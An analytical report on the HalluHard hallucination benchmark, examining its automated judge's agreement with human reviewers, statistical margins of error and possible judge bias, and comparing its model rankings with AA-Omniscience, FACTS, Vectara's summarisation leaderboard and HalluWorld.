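*ThReadMed-QA* is again the best comparison in medicine, because it tested two model families that also appear in HalluHard's launch results. In HalluHard, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 95.7% of its medical claims, and GPT-5 failed on 92.8% without reasoning and 83.8% with it. In *ThReadMed-QA*'s Reddit conversations, the same models' first answers scored 72.3 and 75.2 out of 100 against physicians' answers. An answer earned full marks if it matched the physician's explanation, next steps, safety warnings and level of urgency, and half marks if it had one defined shortcoming, such as a missing warning.

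Munnangi and Savage didn't ask for citations, and patients' questions on Reddit are more everyday than those in an exam on clinical guidelines. Even so, the two results are hard to reconcile if a HalluHard failure usually means bad medical advice. It seems more likely that these models can often give roughly the advice a doctor would, but can't cite a document that supports every detail.

Their medical answers were still far from safe to rely on. GPT-5, the best of the five models, gave a fully correct answer only 41.2% of the time over whole conversations. Nearly a third of Claude Haiku 4.5's conversations contained both a fully correct answer and a completely wrong one, and a patient could not easily have told them apart.

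## How far can the rates and the ranking be trusted?

Chance is unlikely to explain Claude Opus 4.5's 8-point lead over GPT-5.2-thinking with web search, but it could easily explain the 1.2-point gap between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 without web search. The automated judge is a bigger source of doubt because its verdicts on content differed from people's about one time in eight, and the launch paper doesn't show which models those differences helped or hurt.

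### How often people agreed with the judge

Fan and colleagues checked their automated judge against human reviewers twice. In the first check, two postgraduate students independently listed the claims in ten answers to research questions and decided whether each reference and its content were correct. The team compared the students' verdicts with those of three automated judges: its own, an OpenAI model with web search, and SAFE, an older method that relies on search snippets. In the second check, one person reviewed 100 randomly chosen legal claims that HalluHard's judge had already assessed.

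| Comparison | Agreement on references (%) | Agreement on content (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Research: one student and the other | 93.5 | 92.5 |
| Research: HalluHard's judge and the students | 97.0 | 87.9 |
| Research: OpenAI web search and the students | 98.0 | 84.9 |
| Research: SAFE and the students | 94.0 | 81.8 |
| Law: HalluHard's judge and one reviewer | 94 | 86 |

The judge was good at finding claims. It extracted 128, including all 120 that both students had found. Seven of the other eight were valid claims that at least one student had missed, and one was a mistake.

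The judge did about as well on references as another person would. On content, it matched the students less often than they matched each other, but more often than either alternative did. One alternative, OpenAI's web search, came close but cost about three times as much.

The judge probably falls further short of the students on content than the table suggests. The students' two agreement rates don't both fit a sample of 120 claims, but they do fit 107, with the students agreeing on 100 references and 99 content verdicts. The judge's scores would then be 97 out of 100 on references and 87 out of 99 on content. If this reconstruction is right, the team scored the judge only on claims where the students agreed, which leaves out the most debatable ones. On each of the eight disputed content verdicts, the judge could have agreed with only one student. Counting each of those as half right lowers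 its agreement with a typical student to about 85%, compared with 92.5% between the students.

On the same reconstruction, the judge beat SAFE by six claims and OpenAI's web search by three. This is weak evidence for ranking the three methods, especially since all the claims came from ten answers.

The agreement rates are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't say which models wrote those answers. If they came from a model like Opus 4.5 without search, which failed on 84.0% of its research claims, a judge that failed every claim without reading it would agree with people roughly 84% of the time, and 87.9% would be only slightly better. If only 30% of the claims were bad, the best strategy without reading would be to pass every claim, which would produce 70% agreement. Publishing the judge's false alarms and missed errors separately would resolve the ambiguity.

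In the legal check, the reviewer was asked whether they agreed with the judge's decision, and knowing that decision may have nudged them towards agreeing. There was also no second reviewer, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed.

The team reports no human check for medicine or coding, which together make up half of every model's average. Such a check is feasible. For *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026), two of the paper's authors labelled 150 medical claims without seeing the automated judge's verdicts. Labelling that many claims would take 12 or 13 hours at the pace of HalluHard's students.

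In coding, even rare errors by the judge could add up, because one false alarm fails a whole answer. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of valid function calls, about 18% of flawless answers with 20 calls would fail. Only 15.8% of the answers from GPT-5.2-thinking with search failed for any reason, so the judge must wrongly flag less than 1% of that model's valid calls, unless its answers tend to contain fewer than 20 calls.

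### The judge makes mistakes in both directions

When the judge is wrong about a reference, it is often too strict. For example, it rejected the physics article because the last page number was off by one. It also failed a citation to *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice*, 339 F.3d 388, a 2003 decision by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The judge found the opinion online but couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers, which the human reviewer found to be correct. Search results with too little evidence were the most common cause of the judge's errors on legal references.

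The judge can be too strict or too lenient about content. For example, it rejected a claim that teachers should ask guiding questions, such as "Can you draw a diagram?", instead of solving a problem for the student. The claim cited a 2006 book by Dweck on how students respond to struggle, which supports the general advice but doesn't contain the example questions. Fan and colleagues list this as a mistake by their judge, although the verdict follows from their rule that the source must support every part of a claim.

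The example where the benchmark's judge was too lenient involves a trademark case about "Fish-Fri", a Zatarain's product. The court treated the name as descriptive despite its phonetic spelling. The tested model turned this into a broader rule about puns and double meanings, and the benchmark's judge accepted it. The human reviewer rejected the claim because the court's opinion states no such rule. For a lawyer, this is the worse kind of mistake because the case is real and on the right subject, which makes the error harder to notice.

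Strict judging of references has a limited effect on the rates. Even if every reference failure in the research questions were a pedantic objection to a sound claim, discounting them would lower Opus 4.5's hallucination rate with search from 29.6% to 22.6% and GPT-5.2-thinking's from 52.6% to 46.2%, and the gap between the two would hardly change.

The judge's strictness about content matters more. If the judge misjudges 12% of claims, Opus 4.5's true hallucination rate on research questions with search could range from about 18%, if all the mistakes are false alarms, to about 42%, if they are all missed errors. The real figure is probably well inside that range because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel out.

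The judge's two kinds of error don't cancel out completely, however. If it wrongly fails 12% of sound claims and wrongly passes 12% of bad ones, a true hallucination rate of 20% would appear as 27%, and a true rate of 90% as 80%. The differences between models would look smaller than they are, but the ranking would stay the same.

The ranking could change if the judge made more mistakes about one model than another, which might happen because the models cite different kinds of sources. GPT-5.2-thinking cited more research papers than Opus 4.5, which cited more encyclopedic pages. The judge receives only about 1,500 words of evidence, so it is more likely to miss a supporting passage in a long paper than in a short encyclopedia entry. It would then wrongly flag more of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims as hallucinations.

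In an extreme case, the judge would make no mistakes about Opus 4.5 but wrongly fail 12 of every 100 claims by GPT-5.2-thinking. After correcting for those errors, Opus 4.5 would still lead by 11 points on research questions and about 8 in medicine, but it would fall behind in law, where it now leads by only 2.6 points. Its overall lead of 8.0 points would disappear, because a 12-point correction in three of the four domains lowers GPT-5.2-thinking's average by 9 points.

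A bias that large is unlikely. Onweller and colleagues, who used different questions and a separate judging system, also found that GPT-5.2's citations failed to support its claims far more often than Opus 4.5's. The HalluHard team could test for bias directly by having people recheck a random sample of claims from each configuration without knowing which model made them.

### An OpenAI model judges OpenAI's competitors

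The judge in all four domains is GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, and seven of the 17 configurations in the launch ranking are also OpenAI's. A judge might favour models from its own developer, perhaps because they phrase things similarly or make the same mistakes.

If there was any favouritism, it wasn't enough to stop an Anthropic model from finishing first or to lift GPT-5-mini above 12th place. The judge also compares each claim with a document, which leaves less room for preference than deciding which answer is better.

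The concern is most serious in coding. GPT-5.2-thinking with search had errors in 15.8% of its answers, compared with 29.0% for Opus 4.5, and no person checked the judge's verdicts. If a GPT model uses a nonexistent function that the judge also treats as real, the judge may not look it up. Any such bias would make the headline ranking understate Opus 4.5's lead.

Without search, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are also close enough that a bias of just over a point could reverse their order.

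A second judge from another company would help measure the problem. OpenAI's web search, the alternative the team tested, doesn't serve this purpose. *YouRA* (2026), a paper on automated research agents, uses judges from four developers: Grok 4.3, GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It reports how many problems at least one judge flagged and how many all four flagged. Because the judges disagree, these counts differ, and the paper does not use them alone as a ranking. If HalluHard also reported results from several judges, readers could see whether the order of the models depends on the judge.

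*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) also uses GPT-5-mini, to trace citation mistakes in systems where several AI agents write a report together. Two tests with the same judge may miss the same errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between tests with different judges.

### The margin of error

Fan and colleagues say that up to 1,500 claims per domain are enough for a reliable estimate, but their results table has no margins of error. The margins below are this report's rough calculations from the published rates and sample sizes.

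If a hallucination rate p comes from n independent items, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

For Opus 4.5 with search, assuming the full 1,500 claims in each citation-based domain and 600 coding answers, this gives 1.21 points in law, 1.18 in research, 1.17 in medicine and 1.85 in coding. The standard error of the four-domain average is

¼ × √(1.21² + 1.18² + 1.17² + 1.85²) = 0.69 points.

The 30.2% average has a 95% margin of error of about ±1.4 points. Coding contributes the most uncertainty because it has the fewest items.

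This margin is too narrow because claims from the same conversation aren't independent. A standard correction multiplies each squared standard error by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of items per conversation and r is the correlation between any two of them. Each conversation has up to 15 sampled claims, or three answers in coding. If r is 0.1, the multipliers are 2.4 for claims and 1.2 for coding answers, and the margin grows to ±1.9 points.

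The r value of 0.1 is an assumption taken from Zhao and colleagues' result for biographies, and the true value for HalluHard may be higher. Doubling r to 0.2 raises the margin only to ±2.2, so about ±2 is a reasonable estimate.

The gap between two models' rates is less certain than either rate, because both rates are estimates. The next table gives 95% margins for four gaps. The margins in the last column are for the worst case, in which all the items in a conversation pass or fail together.

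| Comparison | Gap (points) | Margin if independent | Margin if r = 0.1 | Margin if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking, both with search | 8.0 | ±1.9 | ±2.6 | ±6.1 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking and GPT-5.2 | 5.0 | ±1.9 | ±2.6 | ±5.9 |
| GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 | 1.2 | ±1.9 | ±2.5 | ±5.6 |
| Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9 | ±1.8 | ±2.4 | ±5.4 |

Opus 4.5's lead with search is larger than the margin of error even in the worst case. GPT-5.2's lead over Opus 4.5 without search is smaller than the margin of error even if every claim is independent, so fourth and fifth place are effectively tied. Nine of the 16 gaps between neighbours in the launch ranking are under 2.5 points, and most of those could be due to chance.

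The margins of error on the gaps between models may be slightly too wide. The models answered the same seed questions, so an unusually hard set would raise the rates of any two models and have less effect on the difference between them. But the margins cover only sampling error. If the judge is systematically too strict, running more questions would narrow the margins without correcting that bias.

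### What happened when the team ran models again

The temperature test is the launch paper's closest equivalent to repeated runs. Raising the temperature, which controls randomness, from 0 to 1 lowered Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate without search by only 0.4 points. Its rate rose by 1.3 points in law and fell by 1.8 in research, 0.9 in medicine and 0.5 in coding. The largest change for any model in a single domain was 4.8 points, for GLM-4.7-thinking in law.

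Fan and colleagues conclude that temperature has a negligible effect, citing a medical study in which setting it to zero didn't significantly reduce hallucinations. The reruns support that conclusion for the averages, but they also suggest that chance alone can produce a difference of 4 or 5 points in a single domain.

But the reruns presumably used the same seed questions, so they don't show how much the rates would change with different questions. The reruns also covered only models without search. With search on, the rates can also vary because the pages a model finds can change from one day to the next.

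According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. Opus 4.5's lead with search is more than a few points, but many of the other gaps in the ranking are not.

A model's average score can also stay stable while its individual answers vary. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but their average score was 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related prompts. HalluHard's averages likewise don't show whether a model that cites a guideline correctly once would do so again if asked the same question.

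### Claims and questions that differ between models

A model can lower its hallucination rate by leaving doubtful statements uncited. HalluHard doesn't report how well each model followed the instruction to cite every factual claim. Counting the uncited factual sentences in each model's answers would show whether this affects the ranking.

Answers with few cited claims also count for less. The team responds to the concern about short answers by sampling a fixed five claims from each answer, but some answers don't contain five. An answer with two claims has two fifths the weight of an answer with five, and an answer with none has no weight. GPT-5.2 without reasoning produced 1,267 of a possible 1,500 legal claims, so at least 47 of its 300 legal answers had fewer than five.

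This could affect close comparisons. If GPT-5.2 had supplied the 233 missing claims, its rate in law would have been 39.2% if they were all sound and 54.7% if they were all hallucinations, instead of 46.4%. Its four-domain average would have been between 57.0% and 60.9%, and the upper figure is worse than Opus 4.5's 60.0%. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is another reason to treat the two models as tied.

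The follow-up questions also differ between models, so up to two thirds of the judged claims come from answers to questions that no other model received. A model that gives a detailed, technical first answer may get harder follow-ups.

Comparing only the first answers would remove this problem. The team already has those results and plots the rates turn by turn. Using a third of the data would widen the margin on Opus 4.5's average with search from about ±1.9 to ±2.6 points, again assuming r = 0.1. That is still precise enough to detect a gap of 8 points. But the comparison would lose the multi-turn part of the test, one of the main reasons for using HalluHard.

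Differences between search tools are harder to remove. The judge relies on Google results, so if a model's search tool finds a genuine page that Google doesn't return, the judge may conclude that the source doesn't exist. The *Chapa* citation shows that incomplete search results can lead the judge to reject a correct reference.

### Independent checks

No outside group appears to have published a full rerun of HalluHard, although Fan and colleagues have released the scripts for one. Their paper also includes the number of questions and claims, and examples of the instructions given to the tested models and the judge.

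Developers' own hallucination tests can be much less open. Fortune (2026) quoted two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, as saying that OpenAI's document on its GPT-6 Astra model gave "barely any details" about the company's internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items. Without that number, an outsider can't calculate even the simplest margin of error.

Because HalluHard's questions are public, later models may have trained on them. This can't have directly affected the launch results, because developers had released all the tested models by the end of December 2025, more than a month before the paper came out. Most of the legal questions, though, came from an earlier study and may already have been in some models' training data. Having seen a question would help a model less than it would on a test like SimpleQA, because HalluHard has no answer key to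 memorise and the follow-up questions are new each time.

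## Do other hallucination tests put the same models first?

Other hallucination tests rank the flagship models from HalluHard's launch differently. On HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate with search, and GPT-5.2-thinking had the lowest without it. Gemini 3 Pro was just behind Opus 4.5 without search, but it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on the overall scores of two other tests, AA-Omniscience and FACTS, although its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was about 90%. Much of the disagreement arises because the tests count different things as errors and divide by different totals.

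### AA-Omniscience leaves out the correct answers

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released *AA-Omniscience*, a test with 6,000 short questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Models answer from memory and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. In one question, they must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, would mark "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain as not attempted.

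If c answers are correct, i incorrect, p partially correct and a not attempted, the two main scores are

hallucination rate = i ÷ (i + p + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + i + p + a).

A model that gets 56 of 100 questions right, gets 40 wrong and declines the other 4 has an AA-Omniscience hallucination rate of 40 ÷ 44, or 91%. HalluHard includes sound claims in the denominator and leaves out abstentions, so the same record would give 40 ÷ 96, or 42%. A model with 99 right answers and one wrong guess would have a rate of 100% on AA-Omniscience and 1% by HalluHard's method.

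The first model in the example is Gemini 3 Pro, with its numbers rounded. The accuracy and hallucination rates in the next table come from an early 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. The other columns are calculated from those two. All figures except the index are percentages.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | AA-Omniscience rate | Rate by HalluHard's method | Index |
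|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, high effort | 55.9 | 40.1 | 4.0 | 90.9 | 41.8 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning on | 45.7 | 32.5 | 21.8 | 59.8 | 41.5 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 37.7 | 37.7 | 24.6 | 60.6 | 50.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, xhigh effort | 43.8 | 44.8 | 11.4 | 79.7 | 50.6 | −1 |

Scored by HalluHard's method, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 almost tie on AA-Omniscience, as they did on HalluHard itself without search (61.9% and 60.0%). Their AA-Omniscience hallucination rates are 31 points apart because Gemini 3 Pro guessed at nearly all the questions it couldn't answer, while Opus 4.5 declined far more often. Gemini 3 Pro also knew more of the answers.

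Which of the two models is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. The index deducts one point for each, so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% sure. On these figures, Gemini 3 Pro stays ahead until the penalty for a wrong answer is about 1.3 times the reward for a right one. At a penalty of 3 points, Opus 4.5 would lead comfortably, though both scores would be well below zero. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might lower the penalty to half a point, which would widen Gemini 3 Pro's lead. One reason they give is that a model that declined every question would score 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested.

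The hallucination rate is misleading without the accuracy, because answering more questions correctly can raise the rate. A model with 46 right answers, 32 wrong and 22 declined has a rate of 32 ÷ 54, or 59%. If it had answered ten of the declined questions correctly, its rate would be 32 ÷ 44, or 73%, with the same number of wrong answers.

The hallucination rate depends heavily on how often a model guesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy as its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, at 55.3%, but its hallucination rate was lower, at 49.9%. It answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly, compared with 40% for Gemini 3 Pro.

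GPT-5.2 does worse on AA-Omniscience than on HalluHard. At medium effort, the setting HalluHard used, it was wrong as often as it was right. The questions may be part of the reason. Outside law, AA-Omniscience avoids questions about publishing details and page numbers, which HalluHard checks in every citation. GPT-5.2 could be relatively good at remembering sources and less good at isolated facts, but neither test measures the two skills separately.

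Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from medium to xhigh produced more right answers and more wrong ones, because the model declined to answer less than half as often. On HalluHard's legal questions, by contrast, going from medium to high lowered its hallucination rate.

### The scores need dates

Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 on the AA-Omniscience index at its launch in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A few months later it scored 16. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives earlier figures of 54% for its accuracy and 88% for its hallucination rate. The 88% can't be a share of all answers, since more than half were right.

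Grok 4 and GPT-5 also gained about two points of accuracy between the launch paper and the early 2026 leaderboard. This may be because Artificial Analysis changed its questions or grading, so small differences between the two dates mean little.

Artificial Analysis made a larger change in October 2026, when it removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with an index of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

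### FACTS rewards the model that answers more

FACTS, which Google DeepMind published in December 2025, scores models' accuracy on four kinds of task, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025). In the first, models answer short factual questions from memory, such as the boiling point of triphosgene. In the second, they answer questions that take several searches, such as which film by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. In the other two, they answer questions about images and write long answers drawn only from a supplied document. Kaggle, Google's data science platform, runs the tests and keeps some of the questions private, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

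The FACTS score is the plain average of the four accuracies, so higher is better. The paper came out in the same month as GPT-5.2 and covers only the two models before it.

| Model | Memory | Search | Images | Supplied document | FACTS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 46.1 | 69.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 44.1 | 69.6 | 61.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 39.2 | 62.1 | 51.3 |
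| GPT-5.1 | 43.2 | 62.4 | 41.8 | 50.0 | 49.4 |

The memory questions account for about two thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Opus 4.5. Abstention explains little of the gap on these questions, since Opus 4.5 declined only 14% of them and answered just 35.5% of the rest correctly. Gemini 3 Pro led by 46 points in accuracy on these questions, but by only 10 on AA-Omniscience, which also tests memory.

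Google's way of choosing questions may have helped its own model. Cheng and colleagues drafted the answers using Gemini 2.5 Pro with search, and kept only questions for which a Wikipedia page in its results supported the answer. Three people then checked each question, so the answers should be sound, but the set may still favour subjects that Gemini models handle well. Grading is a less likely source of bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only grader, but a mixed panel with OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 produced the same ranking. The paper also labels Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "Thinking" but not Opus 4.5, which may have run with reasoning off. On AA-Omniscience, Opus 4.5's accuracy was five points lower with reasoning off.

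The FACTS search results are more useful for comparison with HalluHard, which has no search score for Gemini 3 Pro and lets each developer supply its own search tool. FACTS gives every model the same tool, Brave Search. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 10.6 points higher than Opus 4.5's, but Opus 4.5 declined 16.9% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro declined 4.4%. On the questions they attempted, Opus 4.5 was right 88.2% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 87.6% and GPT-5 85.5%.

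Gemini 3 Pro was therefore about as reliable as Opus 4.5 when both used the same search tool. The selection of questions probably didn't favour Gemini 3 Pro this time, because the researchers removed any that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search. But a FACTS answer is a name or a number with no citation to check, so Gemini 3 Pro could match Opus 4.5 at finding facts and still misdescribe its sources more often.

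### Summarising a supplied document

Vectara's leaderboard tests summarising rather than memory or search. Vectara, which sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, gives each model more than 7,700 articles and asks for a short summary of each, using only the information in the article. Its own detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries below 0.5, leaving out articles the model declined to summarise.

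When Vectara announced this version of the test in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, led with a hallucination rate of 3.3%. The newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and ranked outside the top 25. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10%. The announcement gives no rates for Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2.

On HalluHard, by contrast, larger models did better within each family. Summarizing an article requires little outside knowledge, so a large model's better memory helps little. The model may even do worse if it adds background or draws inferences, which Vectara's instructions forbid. Vectara doesn't test this explanation.

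The document task in FACTS gives partial support. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro at 74.2% and about level with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9%. Gemini 3 Pro's 31.0% failure rate is more than twice its rate on Vectara's test, although both tests judge whole responses. FACTS also fails responses that are too vague to meet the user's request, and its tasks include answering questions and rewriting documents as well as summarising them.

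The FACTS judges are also less reliable than a score reported to a decimal place suggests. On 320 responses that people had rated, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human verdict 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. A judge that passed every response would have agreed about 79% of the time. Cheng and colleagues sensibly chose the judges using a measure that gives equal weight to good and bad responses, on which passing everything scores poorly. Still, a gap of a few points on this task is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

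Gemini 3 Pro's failure rates on all these tests range from 13.6% to 90.9%:

| Test | What counts as a failure | Out of | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluHard, without search | An unsupported claim, or code with an invented element | Judged claims or coding answers | 61.9 |
| AA-Omniscience, early 2026 | A wrong short answer | Questions not answered correctly | 90.9 |
| FACTS, memory | Any response that isn't correct | All questions | 23.6 |
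| FACTS, search | Any response that isn't correct | All questions | 16.2 |
| FACTS, supplied document | An unsupported claim or an unhelpful response | All responses | 31.0 |
| Vectara | A summary that the detector flags | Articles summarised | 13.6 |

### HalluWorld removes the judge

HalluHard, FACTS and Vectara's leaderboard all rely on AI judges that sometimes disagree with people. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, May 2026) instead uses small artificial worlds in which software records every fact, so no judge has to look anything up. In one set of tests, a model reads descriptions of rooms containing objects, doors, fires and floods, then answers questions about what is there, how many there are, or what an action will cause. The software checks each answer against the state of the world. Other tests use chess positions and records of work in a computer terminal.

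This control lets the researchers change one condition at a time. When they gave GPT-5.4-mini the same rooms as a map made of keyboard characters instead of a list of objects, its error rate rose from 15.4% to 29.0%. In some rooms, they also posted notices that contradicted what the model had observed, to test whether it would rely on the notices or its observations.

HalluWorld includes newer models from two of the developers behind HalluHard's three launch flagships, but not the flagships themselves. Error rates in the room tests were 5.0% for GPT-5.5 and 5.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both made few mistakes about things directly in view (0.4% and 3.7%) and many more about cause and effect (25.3% and 20.1%). With reasoning turned on, Opus 4.6's overall rate rose slightly to 6.4%.

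Fan and colleagues probably wouldn't call many of these errors hallucinations. A model that wrongly predicts where a fire will spread has the facts but reasons badly from them, which they treat as a separate problem. Liu and colleagues count any claim that is false in the artificial world as a hallucination. Their method makes grading far more certain, but it can't show whether a model would misdescribe a real court ruling. It also still relies on AI for the terminal questions, which GPT-5.4 wrote, and a badly written question could cause a correct answer to be marked as an error.

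### Which test to use

HalluHard's results with search are useful to a lawyer or researcher who needs claims with reliable citations. AA-Omniscience is more relevant to short factual questions that a model must answer from memory, and its index is a better starting point than its hallucination rate. How often a model is wrong matters more to someone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one, and Opus 4.5 was wrong less often than Gemini 3 Pro.

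The FACTS search task suits developers who plan to connect a model to an outside search tool and want to know how often it will find the right answer. A company that wants summaries of its own contracts would learn more from Vectara's leaderboard, where a small model may well beat a flagship. HalluWorld is most useful to people building agents, because it tests whether a model keeps track of what it has seen and can predict the effects of its actions.
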